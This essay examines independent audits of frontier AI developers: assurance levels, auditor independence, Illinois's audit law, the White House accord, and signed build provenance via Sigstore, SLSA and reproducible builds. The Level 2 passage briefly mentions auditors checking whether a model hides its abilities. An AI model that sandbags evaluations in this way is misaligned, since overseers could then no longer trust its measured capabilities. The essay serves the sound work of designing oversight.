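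In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a certification for AI systems and agents. According to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, they describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk these pose. Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assurance, writes in *Schellman CEO* that it combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. The scheme is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. Business risk overlaps only partly with the dangers a system card covers. A customer may worry most about an agent that deletes files, but a system card also has to cover whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

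### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, adapts the idea of assurance levels to the leading AI companies. Brundage co-founded AVERI, a non-profit organisation that promotes such audits. The paper gives the following durations, costs and dates, and stresses that the costs are very uncertain:

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When auditors could be ready |
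|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible in January 2026 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

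**Level 1** covers a single system. Auditors have API access to several versions of the model, can switch some safety filters on and off, and get a limited amount of private information. Using their own tests and some red-teaming, they can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard methods, basic safeguard failures, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They can't expect to find abilities that take skill to draw out, or anything the company deliberately hides, because they take most of its statements on trust. The paper concedes that this would not count as an audit in some other fields. The week or less that Apollo and AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still be shorter than the usual Level 1 audit.

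**Level 2** gives the auditor grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, internal safety documents and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations to check that it ran them as described, and looks for signs that a model is hiding its abilities. Statistical signatures help confirm that the model under audit is the one customers use. This is the first level at which someone might rerun the invented company's 400 requests. The auditor could also discover the missing role-play run, since the paper lists cherry-picked results among the problems level 2 can detect.

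Sampling limits what the auditor will find. If a card reports 50 evaluations, three of which are wrong, and the auditor reruns ten at random, there is about a 50% chance that the ten include none of the wrong ones. Level 2 can also miss secret training runs, sophisticated fraud, and problems in systems nobody sampled.

**Level 3** gives auditors white-box access to every model and lets them examine any system, process or decision. They monitor models continuously and review big decisions, such as training runs and releases, as they happen. A certificate lapses automatically when something important changes. This is the first level to use cryptographic evidence, in the form of logs and records of computing use that outsiders can trace to their origin. Auditors should be able to detect most concealment and any large undisclosed training run. They could still miss a very sophisticated deception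 that involved a compromised monitoring system, collusion between several parties or hardware tampering by a supplier.

**Level 4** applies when auditors must assume that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat, such as when they check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Hardware attests to the work it has done, and tamper-evident logs run across the company's infrastructure. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart and offer rewards to whistleblowers. According to the paper, auditors can be expected to catch even fairly small hidden training runs, but they could miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in a well-studied cryptographic algorithm.

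At levels 3 and 4, cryptography supports auditors who can also ask questions, inspect the premises and investigate anything the logs don't cover. Under the three-tier proposal for system cards, however, a company could earn the cryptographic label by publishing a hash and a signature without giving anyone access. This might provide stronger evidence of integrity than a level 2 audit, but much weaker evidence of completeness.

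The levels also combine how much of the company the auditor covers with how thoroughly the auditor checks it, two things ISAE 3000 keeps separate. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor could give reasonable assurance on the single figure of 2%. Under the AI Assurance Levels, greater confidence comes with a wider examination of the company. The paper argues that a correct finding about one product can mislead if the company is running a riskier model internally. Desai makes a similar point about customers who mistake a narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. That is a good argument for auditing whole companies, but ISAE 3000's separation seems more useful for labelling individual claims in a card, provided the label states exactly what the auditor covered.

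The paper's sample conclusions don't always match the accountants' wording. The level 1 sample reads "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", which resembles limited assurance. In the level 2 sample, the auditors report that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. This is closer to a list of findings than to an opinion on whether the model is safe.

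### Progress towards level 2

By early December 2026, the forecast date for level 2 had passed, but no published audit clearly met its full description. METR's pilot with four companies came close in some respects. But according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release.

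GovAI reports that chief executives of leading AI companies have since committed to hosting embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators would get access to internal systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. GovAI recommends that the assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. This would provide much of the access that level 2 requires and some of what level 3 requires, but in September GovAI was still urging companies to start.

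The forecast was about when auditors could do the work, and it was conditional on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets, so the lack of a published audit doesn't prove it wrong. The forecast still looks optimistic, though the dates for levels 3 and 4 have not yet passed. Early 2027 is only weeks away, and routine level 3 audits by then seem unlikely when level 2 audits are not yet routine.

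Auditors also lack detailed instructions. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and says real audits need something more ambitious and much more detailed.

### Criteria for "safe enough"

Financial auditors work with settled criteria. Thousands of companies follow the same accounting standards, which specify when to count a sale as revenue and how to value a factory. Auditors still use judgement, but two competent auditors with the same records should usually reach similar answers.

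Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable criteria let different people measure the same thing with reasonably consistent results. The count of 8 in 400 could probably meet these conditions if the marking rule were clear. Comparing it with the 5% limit is simple arithmetic, but the limit's neutrality is doubtful because the company chose it and had an interest in passing. "Safe enough to release" falls far short on reliability, since experts who agreed on every test result could still disagree about the verdict. If an auditor finds the criteria unsuitable before accepting the work and can't get them changed, the auditor normally has to decline it as an assurance engagement.

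A company can write its own criteria without waiting for the whole industry to agree on them, as long as they are suitable and available to the report's intended readers. The availability requirement would rule out a private marking rule. But an auditor who applies the company's criteria can only give assurance that the company met them. If the hypothetical company had set its limit at 10%, an auditor could have confirmed just as confidently that it passed.

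Developers don't always set criteria definite enough to audit. For example, Mowshowitz asked Anthropic what score would have crossed its biological threshold, and without an answer an auditor couldn't check the decision. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that Google DeepMind make its safety thresholds measurable and establish an independent audit. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that providers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them, which would give auditors something to check but not a standard of safety. Accountants hope to help write the missing criteria, and a report described by the NYSSCPA, New York's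 society of accountants, recommends that they do.

Illinois has required audits before anyone has settled these questions. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must have an audit every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, so the work should resemble a SOC 2 report in some ways.

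The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't specify limited or reasonable assurance. In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the rules for auditing financial statements, which assume that accounting criteria already exist. This version of the Act requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", but the developer writes the safety framework and sets its danger thresholds.

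A White House accord of 29 September 2026 also calls for outside assessments of whether developers' controls work. Desai warns that two developers could meet this commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour, because the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do them. Some states have begun to address this. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California will convene working groups on standards for AI auditors and set up an auditor register, and that Virginia is studying a licence.

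The Illinois penalties may not be enough to secure a thorough audit. Levi and colleagues report that a developer that fails to have one can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations. The maximum first penalty is about the same as the minimum cost of a level 2 audit, as estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

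## The independence of auditors

An auditor is independent to the extent that it has no incentive to be too lenient or too harsh with the company it audits. Suppose an auditor reads the invented company's log and finds that the model complied with 28 requests, not 8. Customers benefit only if the auditor reports this, but an auditor that hopes for another contract next year has a reason to accept whatever explanation the company offers.

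Independence depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who may publish the findings, and what other business the two parties do together. A company that selects its auditor can choose a lenient one, replace a strict one, or turn a particular evaluator away. Anthropic turned one away when it declined to submit a model to AISI, as *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reports. If the company sets the scope, it can ask for a check of the 400 plain requests and leave out the role-play version. If it controls publication, it can withhold the finding of 28. An auditor that also sells the company advice may stand to lose much more than the audit fee if the company replaces it.

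### Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work will include red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, and Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead it. Few outsiders have had such access. There is no obvious reason to doubt Faculty's skill.

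Its independence is much weaker. Anthropic selected Accenture and will fund the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so a damning report on Claude could be awkward for those clients. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. These ties don't prove that Faculty will soften a finding, but someone who read "independently evaluated by Accenture" in a system card wouldn't learn about them.

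Anthropic concedes part of the problem. Stanciuc reports that the company thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and is itself paying Accenture because neither exists yet.

Publication has caused more friction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised something similar days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The companies feared evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals.

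Both companies qualified this account in their replies, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details, doesn't want to approve whole reports, and lets reviewers disclose that it has made large cuts.

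If OpenAI deletes a paragraph and the evaluator can say so, readers know that something is missing, but if a company can refuse to approve a report, readers may never learn that it exists. Even limited cuts can be a problem. Another person told Reuters that the information a company considers most secret can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

### The experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat

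The best evidence that such arrangements affect what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required plants with high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator.

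The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for the new system and left the other 240, the control group, under the old one. It ran for two years and changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
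- Staff from engineering colleges revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audits and measured the same pollutants again. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

The researchers also had pollution measured again at the control plants, which were still audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, as if many had been chosen to show compliance.

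Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked for plants in both groups at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new system. Incompetence is therefore a poor explanation for the false readings, since these firms could evidently measure pollution accurately when they had reason to.

Plants in the treatment group then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured. If emissions followed a bell curve, that cut would move the median plant to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Both groups faced the same limits and penalties, so the most likely reason is that plants no longer expected their auditors to hide serious violations.

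The experiment cannot show how much each measure contributed. Random assignment might have caused most of the 80% drop in false reports, or back-checks alone might have been enough to produce it. To separate the effects of just the first three measures, the researchers would have needed eight groups of about 59 plants, one for each combination. A legislature that adopted only one of the measures could not count on the same drop.

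AI auditing also differs from the Gujarat scheme in scale. The scheme covered hundreds of plants, so a randomly assigned auditor was unlikely to depend on any one of them. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an auditor would audit the same ones repeatedly even if assigned at random. Random assignment would still stop a developer from dismissing an auditor over an unfavorable report.

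Back-checks should be easier for AI than for chimneys. Suppose the auditor certifies the invented company's count of 8 compliances in 400 answers, although the log contains 28, so 20 verdicts are wrong. A second body that regraded 40 answers at random would have about an 88% chance of catching at least one of them. It would probably catch about two, and honest graders sometimes disagree that often. But if the auditor's verdicts favoured the company in every disagreement, and the same happened in its work for other developers, the pattern would be hard to explain as chance.

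### Inspections of US auditors, and the Brumadinho dam

US law lets a company choose and pay its own financial auditor, but has a public body check the auditor's work. Congress created that body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Its inspectors examine a selection of each large accounting firm's audits, much as the engineering staff revisited plants in Gujarat.

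In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that 39% of the audits it examined had at least one serious deficiency, down from 46% the year before. For the four largest accountancy firms the figure was 20%, down from 26%. In these deficient audits, the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been right. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so 39% is probably higher than the rate for all audits.

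Even so, these auditors had settled accounting standards, long experience, and the threat of inspection and lawsuits. AI auditors have much less of this, and no comparable body inspects their work, so nobody knows how often an evaluation report lacks the evidence for its conclusion.

Engineers face the same pressures. In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, declared a mining-waste dam near Brumadinho stable. The mining company Vale, which owned the dam, had hired the subsidiary. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against one kind of failure, below the 1.3 that specialists had recommended. Investigators obtained an internal email in which one of the engineers predicted that Vale would press the firm to sign even if the dam did not pass.

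TÜV SÜD maintains that its declaration complied with the applicable standards and that it bears no legal responsibility for the collapse. Whatever the courts decide, the engineers had the skill to find the low figure. The dispute is over whether they should have signed the declaration after finding it, and whether their client influenced that decision. An AI evaluator who finds a worrying result the day before a release could be in a similar position.

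### Illinois's audit rules

The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 will also work for the companies they audit. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, contains detailed rules on independence, access and reporting. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) confirms that the act as signed has provisions on all three. On the five parts of independence, the rules divide control roughly like this:

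| Part | Rule in the bill | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of using experts in frontier-model safety | Which auditor to hire each year |
| Payment | No payment may depend on the audit's results | The fee, within that rule |
| Scope | Compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, and the internal controls behind it | The content of its own framework |
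| Publication | The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The redactions, which it must describe and justify as far as it safely can |
| Other business | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other | Any dealings that don't count as a financial interest |

The effect of the last row depends on the meaning of "financial interest", which is not in the bill's list of definitions. If it means only owning shares or something similar, a developer could hire one of its largest customers as its auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the rule more broadly, as barring any financial interest between the parties except payment for the audit. On that reading, an arrangement like Accenture's with Anthropic might not qualify. Under either reading, the auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of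 interest and its procedures for managing them, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the law. But the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions could protect dangerous test items, such as questions about pathogens. They could also leave the auditor without the documents it needs to defend a finding that the developer later disputes.

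State officials might see only the redacted report that the public sees. DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep a copy. But the amendment exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some. If the attorney general had an explicit right to read the full report, developers would be less likely to use redactions to hide bad findings, and their secrets would still be kept from competitors.

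Illinois has adopted none of the main changes tested in Gujarat. Developers will choose their auditors and pay them directly, and no one is responsible for repeating a sample of the auditors' work. The ban on fees tied to results is sensible, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. Levi and colleagues note that the state can charge large developers proportional fees to cover the cost of administering the act. Those fees are a possible starting point for central payment, because legislators could extend them to pay for back-checks or for the audits themselves.

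### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Companies should have internal controls over their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive reports from all of them. The accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

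The accord originally had no deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but they have not agreed on a date for the auditor to finish. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their technical controls. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it decides what the auditor should check against. This may not be harmful if the work starts later, but accountants prefer to have suitable criteria first.

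As Desai points out, the accord does not define auditors' qualifications, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might help design a developer's controls and then assess them. It could also agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Either arrangement could apparently satisfy the accord's published terms.

Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do this work. In Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a second critic, an auditor with a similar interest, wants rules for the profession, partly because they would protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors who do the work badly. The argument still deserves consideration, because low prices can drive out careful work when buyers can't judge its quality. But the commercial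 interest is a reason to check whether any proposed qualification would exclude bad auditors or just new ones.

### Accreditation, licences and industry standards

Accreditation means that a recognised body confirms an auditor's competence and impartiality before the auditor takes on work. Desai wants accreditation where appropriate, along with minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and independent review of the work's quality. Of these measures, only quality review would help much with an auditor who is qualified but has started to go easy on a client. This was the problem in Gujarat, where the audit firms could all measure pollution.

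A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further. According to DLA Piper, the federal government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire for their audits. Such an overseer could work like the PCAOB and inspect a sample of audits each year. But developers would still choose among the licensed organisations, so they could pick the most lenient one if the overseer rarely inspected audits or revoked licences.

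Industry is also writing its own standards. The signatories of the accord agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They know the technology better than almost anyone and could settle practical matters such as how to record a test run, but they are poorly placed to decide how independent their own auditors should be.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. In Bak-Coleman's reading, its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop evaluators from worrying that a harsh report will lose them access to the next model.

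That last pressure exists even when the evaluator is unpaid, as METR was in its work for Anthropic, because an evaluator without access has little to publish. A standard can't remove it while access is voluntary, but a law that entitled evaluators to see each new model would.

Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces personal and financial ties between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism. This movement tries to use evidence to do the most good, and has put a lot of money into AI safety. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for the same ties. These ties could make evaluators too lenient if they hope for a job at an AI company, or too quick to see danger if their donors fear AI catastrophe. A tie alone is not evidence that any finding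 was wrong. METR has published both conclusions that supported developers and conclusions that were unwelcome to them.

Government evaluators avoid most commercial ties but can come under political pressure. Staff at the US centre now report to the White House, even though the centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) notes. A White House that wanted a particular model released, or kept off the market, could pressure the people testing it. Public money would solve the payment problem only if the evaluator could also publish without political approval.

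### The case against mandatory audits

Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the Illinois bill. They argued that a mandate was premature without certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. New York had passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act but dropped it after months of negotiation that heavily involved the industry.

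The centre considers the objection weak. Developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and a guaranteed market should attract people to the work. The required audit is also fairly modest, because it does not judge whether the model is safe.

The centre is probably right that demand will produce more auditors, but they may not be both expert and independent. People who understand frontier models well have often learned about them at one of the few companies that make them. Banning all former employees would shrink an already small pool, while a looser rule would let an engineer audit a developer three months after leaving it. AI systems are also changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them, as Krywko observes. A sensible compromise might be to allow former employees to audit after a waiting period, disclose their employment history and have someone else repeat a sample of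 their work.

Cost is a weaker objection to the Illinois law than to a general mandate. The law covers only large developers, for whom a $1 million audit would cost at most 0.2% of revenue, compared with 20% for a start-up with revenue of $5 million. Desai sells audits but warns that smaller developers could be priced out, and says requirements should match the risk. Large companies might welcome a universal requirement because it would burden their smaller rivals more.

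The most serious objection is that audits can push people to produce evidence of safety instead of making systems safer. Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control rather than its work, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. At the invented company, staff might spend the week before a release collecting signatures to show that somebody ran the 400 requests, instead of inventing an attack that nobody had listed. The signatures would complete the auditor's file without making the model safer.

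Auditing developers against their own frameworks also rewards them for making vague commitments, because a company can hardly fail an audit if it promises to test its models "as appropriate" instead of promising to test every model on 400 requests before release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warns that several developers' frameworks are already too vague to audit meaningfully, and wants other states to set substantive standards for them. Until a state does, auditors could counter this incentive by listing each commitment they found too vague to check, so that readers don't assume the developer kept it.

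## Signed records of origin: software supply chains

Someone who regrades the invented company's 400 answers needs to know that the log and marking script are the ones the company used. Software developers have a similar problem. Most people install a finished package rather than source code, and can't easily tell whether the publisher built it from the source code shown online.

Suppose the company publishes its marking script as a package called refusal-marker. If somebody alters the package after the company builds it, so that it overlooks half of the harmful answers, a reviewer who reads the source code will find nothing wrong. Everyone who installs the package will get compliance rates that are too low. The blog post *signing is for the bad days* (2026) recounts a real case of such tampering, in which a maintainer of xz, a widely used compression tool, put a backdoor in the release file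 that was never in the public source code.

Developers use a signed record to show how they built a particular file. The record is much more specific than the form US federal suppliers used to sign, which covered a company's general practices.

### From source code to installed package

To release version 2.1 of refusal-marker, an engineer asks a hosted build service to build it from a specific revision of the source code. The service builds the package, computes its hash and writes a statement in the format of in-toto, an open standard for such records. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a subject, which gives the file's name and hash, and a predicate, which contains the claim about the file. Here the predicate would give the source revision, the build instructions and the service that ran them. A separate field gives the predicate's type so that software can identify the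 kind of claim. The statement goes into a signed envelope.

The service needs a key to sign with, and developers have often managed keys badly. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, dropped its support for older PGP signatures because almost nobody could verify them, according to *signing is for the bad days*. Sigstore, an open-source project, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Overview* describes the process, which for refusal-marker would go like this:

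1. The signing software creates a new pair of keys, one secret and one public.
2. It sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority with an identity token, a short-lived credential that identifies the build job.
3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate linking the public key to that job. The certificate expires within minutes.
4. The software signs the statement and discards the secret key.
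5. It enters the hash, signature and certificate in Rekor, a public transparency log.

A user's software can then hash the downloaded package and compare the result with the statement. It also checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and confirms that the certificate names the expected build job. The last check matters because anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature under their own identity. The user needs a source other than the package to know which job to expect.

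A hash without a signature is weaker evidence. A package hash that a user saved last month can show that the file hasn't changed since, but not that it was the right file then.

### What a transparency log adds

A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to but can't secretly rewrite. The operator hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. Changing any old entry would change the final hash, which the operator signs and publishes. A user needs only 20 other hashes, one for each round of pairing, to confirm that an entry is in a log of about a million (2²⁰) entries.

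Sigstore's *Security model* states that long-term trust in the log requires monitoring, and that an operator could fake times more easily over short periods. An operator could also show different versions of the log to different people, who could detect this by comparing final hashes. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes one kind of monitoring, in which a software project watches for entries under its own identity that none of its releases produced. Such entries would suggest that somebody had stolen the project's credentials.

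If the invented company logged a result of 28 compliances and later replaced it with 8, both entries would remain visible. But the log, like a trial registry, can't show a run that nobody entered.

### The SLSA build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades these records. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels, which have the following effects in the current version, 1.2:

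| Build level | Requirement | What it rules out | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Anything |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Some honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong revision | Anyone can easily forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Undetected changes to the package after the build | Someone with access to the build can interfere with it |
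| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing keys out of their reach | Interference during the build, by all but the most capable attackers | The source code can itself be faulty or malicious |

These protections work only if users check the records. SLSA version 1.2 also grades how projects control changes to their source code. SLSA's *current activities* lists drafts for the build environment and for the outside components a program uses. *Kettle* (2026) proposes binding the record to the package with evidence from the build machine's hardware.

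SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) acknowledges that compromised packages have carried valid signatures. A signature shows where a record came from, but it doesn't make the record true or the software safe. The company's signature on "8 of 400" would be just as valid if the correct number were 28.

According to the same article, users trust each individual developer at level 2 and the build platform at level 3. This is awkward for AI safety tests, because an AI company usually runs them on computers it controls. A test pipeline that signed its results automatically would make casual tampering harder, but the company's engineers could still change the pipeline. An equivalent of level 3 would need a platform they couldn't influence.

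SLSA also defines a format for a summary that a trusted verifier signs after checking several attestations, since few users can check everything themselves. An auditor could sign a similar summary for a system card.

### Reproducible builds

Users who don't want to rely on a build service's record can check some software by rebuilding it. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy. Several people could independently rebuild refusal-marker and compare hashes. If their hashes matched each other but not the published package's, they would have good reason to suspect the publisher's build. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind this work, aims to let third parties agree on whether a build was compromised.

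Reproducible builds are the software method closest to third-party reproduction of a safety test, because outsiders repeat the developer's own procedure. The hashes either match or they don't, so no one has to judge whether the results are close enough. Levsen points out that insecure software is still insecure if it builds reproducibly, and a laboratory can likewise reproduce the result of a bad test.

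By 9 May 2026, rebuilders had matched 97.2% of the packages built for standard 64-bit PCs in the next release of Debian, a free operating system. Contributors had fixed more than 4,300 related bugs over 12 years. The most common causes were timestamps and build-machine folder names that had ended up inside the packages. That month, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The team now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that are no longer reproducible. Levsen adds that maintainers can request exceptions, and that the team isn't yet removing older packages that fail.

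Debian builds its packages centrally and records the environment. Registries for programming languages usually accept packages that developers have built wherever they like, which makes rebuilding much harder. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries with no help from the developers. For packages without attestations, they got these results (the last column is the product of the other two):

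| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | All attempts that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

These figures are generous, because the researchers left out packages with no link to public source code and accepted some harmless differences as matches. The main obstacle was finding the exact revision of the source code. Solarin and colleagues therefore distinguish reproducible builds from verifiable ones. People who have all the inputs may be able to repeat a build perfectly, while outsiders who can't find those inputs can't verify it. Similarly, outsiders can't verify a safety test if the requests it uses are secret, even if people who have the requests can repeat it.

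Packages with attestations matched more often, but mostly not because of the attestations. Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same attested packages with and without the information in the attestations, and found that using this information raised the share of matches by at most 3.6 percentage points. Projects that publish attestations seem to have more orderly build processes to begin with. If signed results in system cards prove more reliable than unsigned ones, the reason may likewise be that careful developers are more likely to sign.

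### How many packages have attestations, and who checks them

Steindler says in *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems* that several registries are moving from PGP signatures to build attestations. Estimates of how common these attestations are vary widely. Solarin and colleagues looked at whole registries, PyPI (2025) counted a year's uploads, and Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, sampled npm packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years.

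| What the researchers or registry counted | Share with attestations |
|---|---|
| Latest release of each package, in four registries | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Uploads to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |
| Regularly updated npm packages, random sample | 25.9% |
| Regularly updated npm packages, popular ones | 51.4% |

The lowest figures include packages that nobody has updated for years. Default settings probably account for some of the recent growth. According to Sigstore, PyPI projects that publish through an approved build service with the standard GitHub tool produce attestations automatically.

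Requiring signatures doesn't mean people will use them. Maven Central, a registry for Java, requires a PGP signature on every file. According to *signing is for the bad days*, developers commonly meet this rule with a key they created once and never thought about again.

There is little evidence that users check signed records of origin. On npm, they have to run a separate command to do so, according to a post on Adventures in Nodeland. In November 2025, pnpm, another program for installing npm packages, added an optional setting that refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than an earlier release's. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public code repositories that had turned it on. Even allowing for private projects, that is a small number for a registry where a single package can have a billion downloads a week.

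The setting can also block legitimate software. In Santos-Grueiro's test, it stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages from installing. In 14 cases the cause was the same security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand without an attestation. The setting could have helped with at most 17.5% of the attacked packages in the study, because the others had no earlier evidence to compare against. Readers of system cards could apply a similar rule. If a developer signed its refusal rates for three models but not for a fourth, readers should ask why, though the reason might be as innocent as it was for the security fix.

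AI coding assistants now install much of the software that people used to install themselves. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) reports 1,920 trials in which an assistant had to install one of six research programs. Many of the copies came with signatures, attestations or other evidence of origin, and some of the signatures were from the wrong party. The assistants opened any of this evidence in only 9 trials (0.5%) and never ran a command to verify it. In a smaller test, the most capable model, which cost about $1 per trial, did not verify any of the evidence either.

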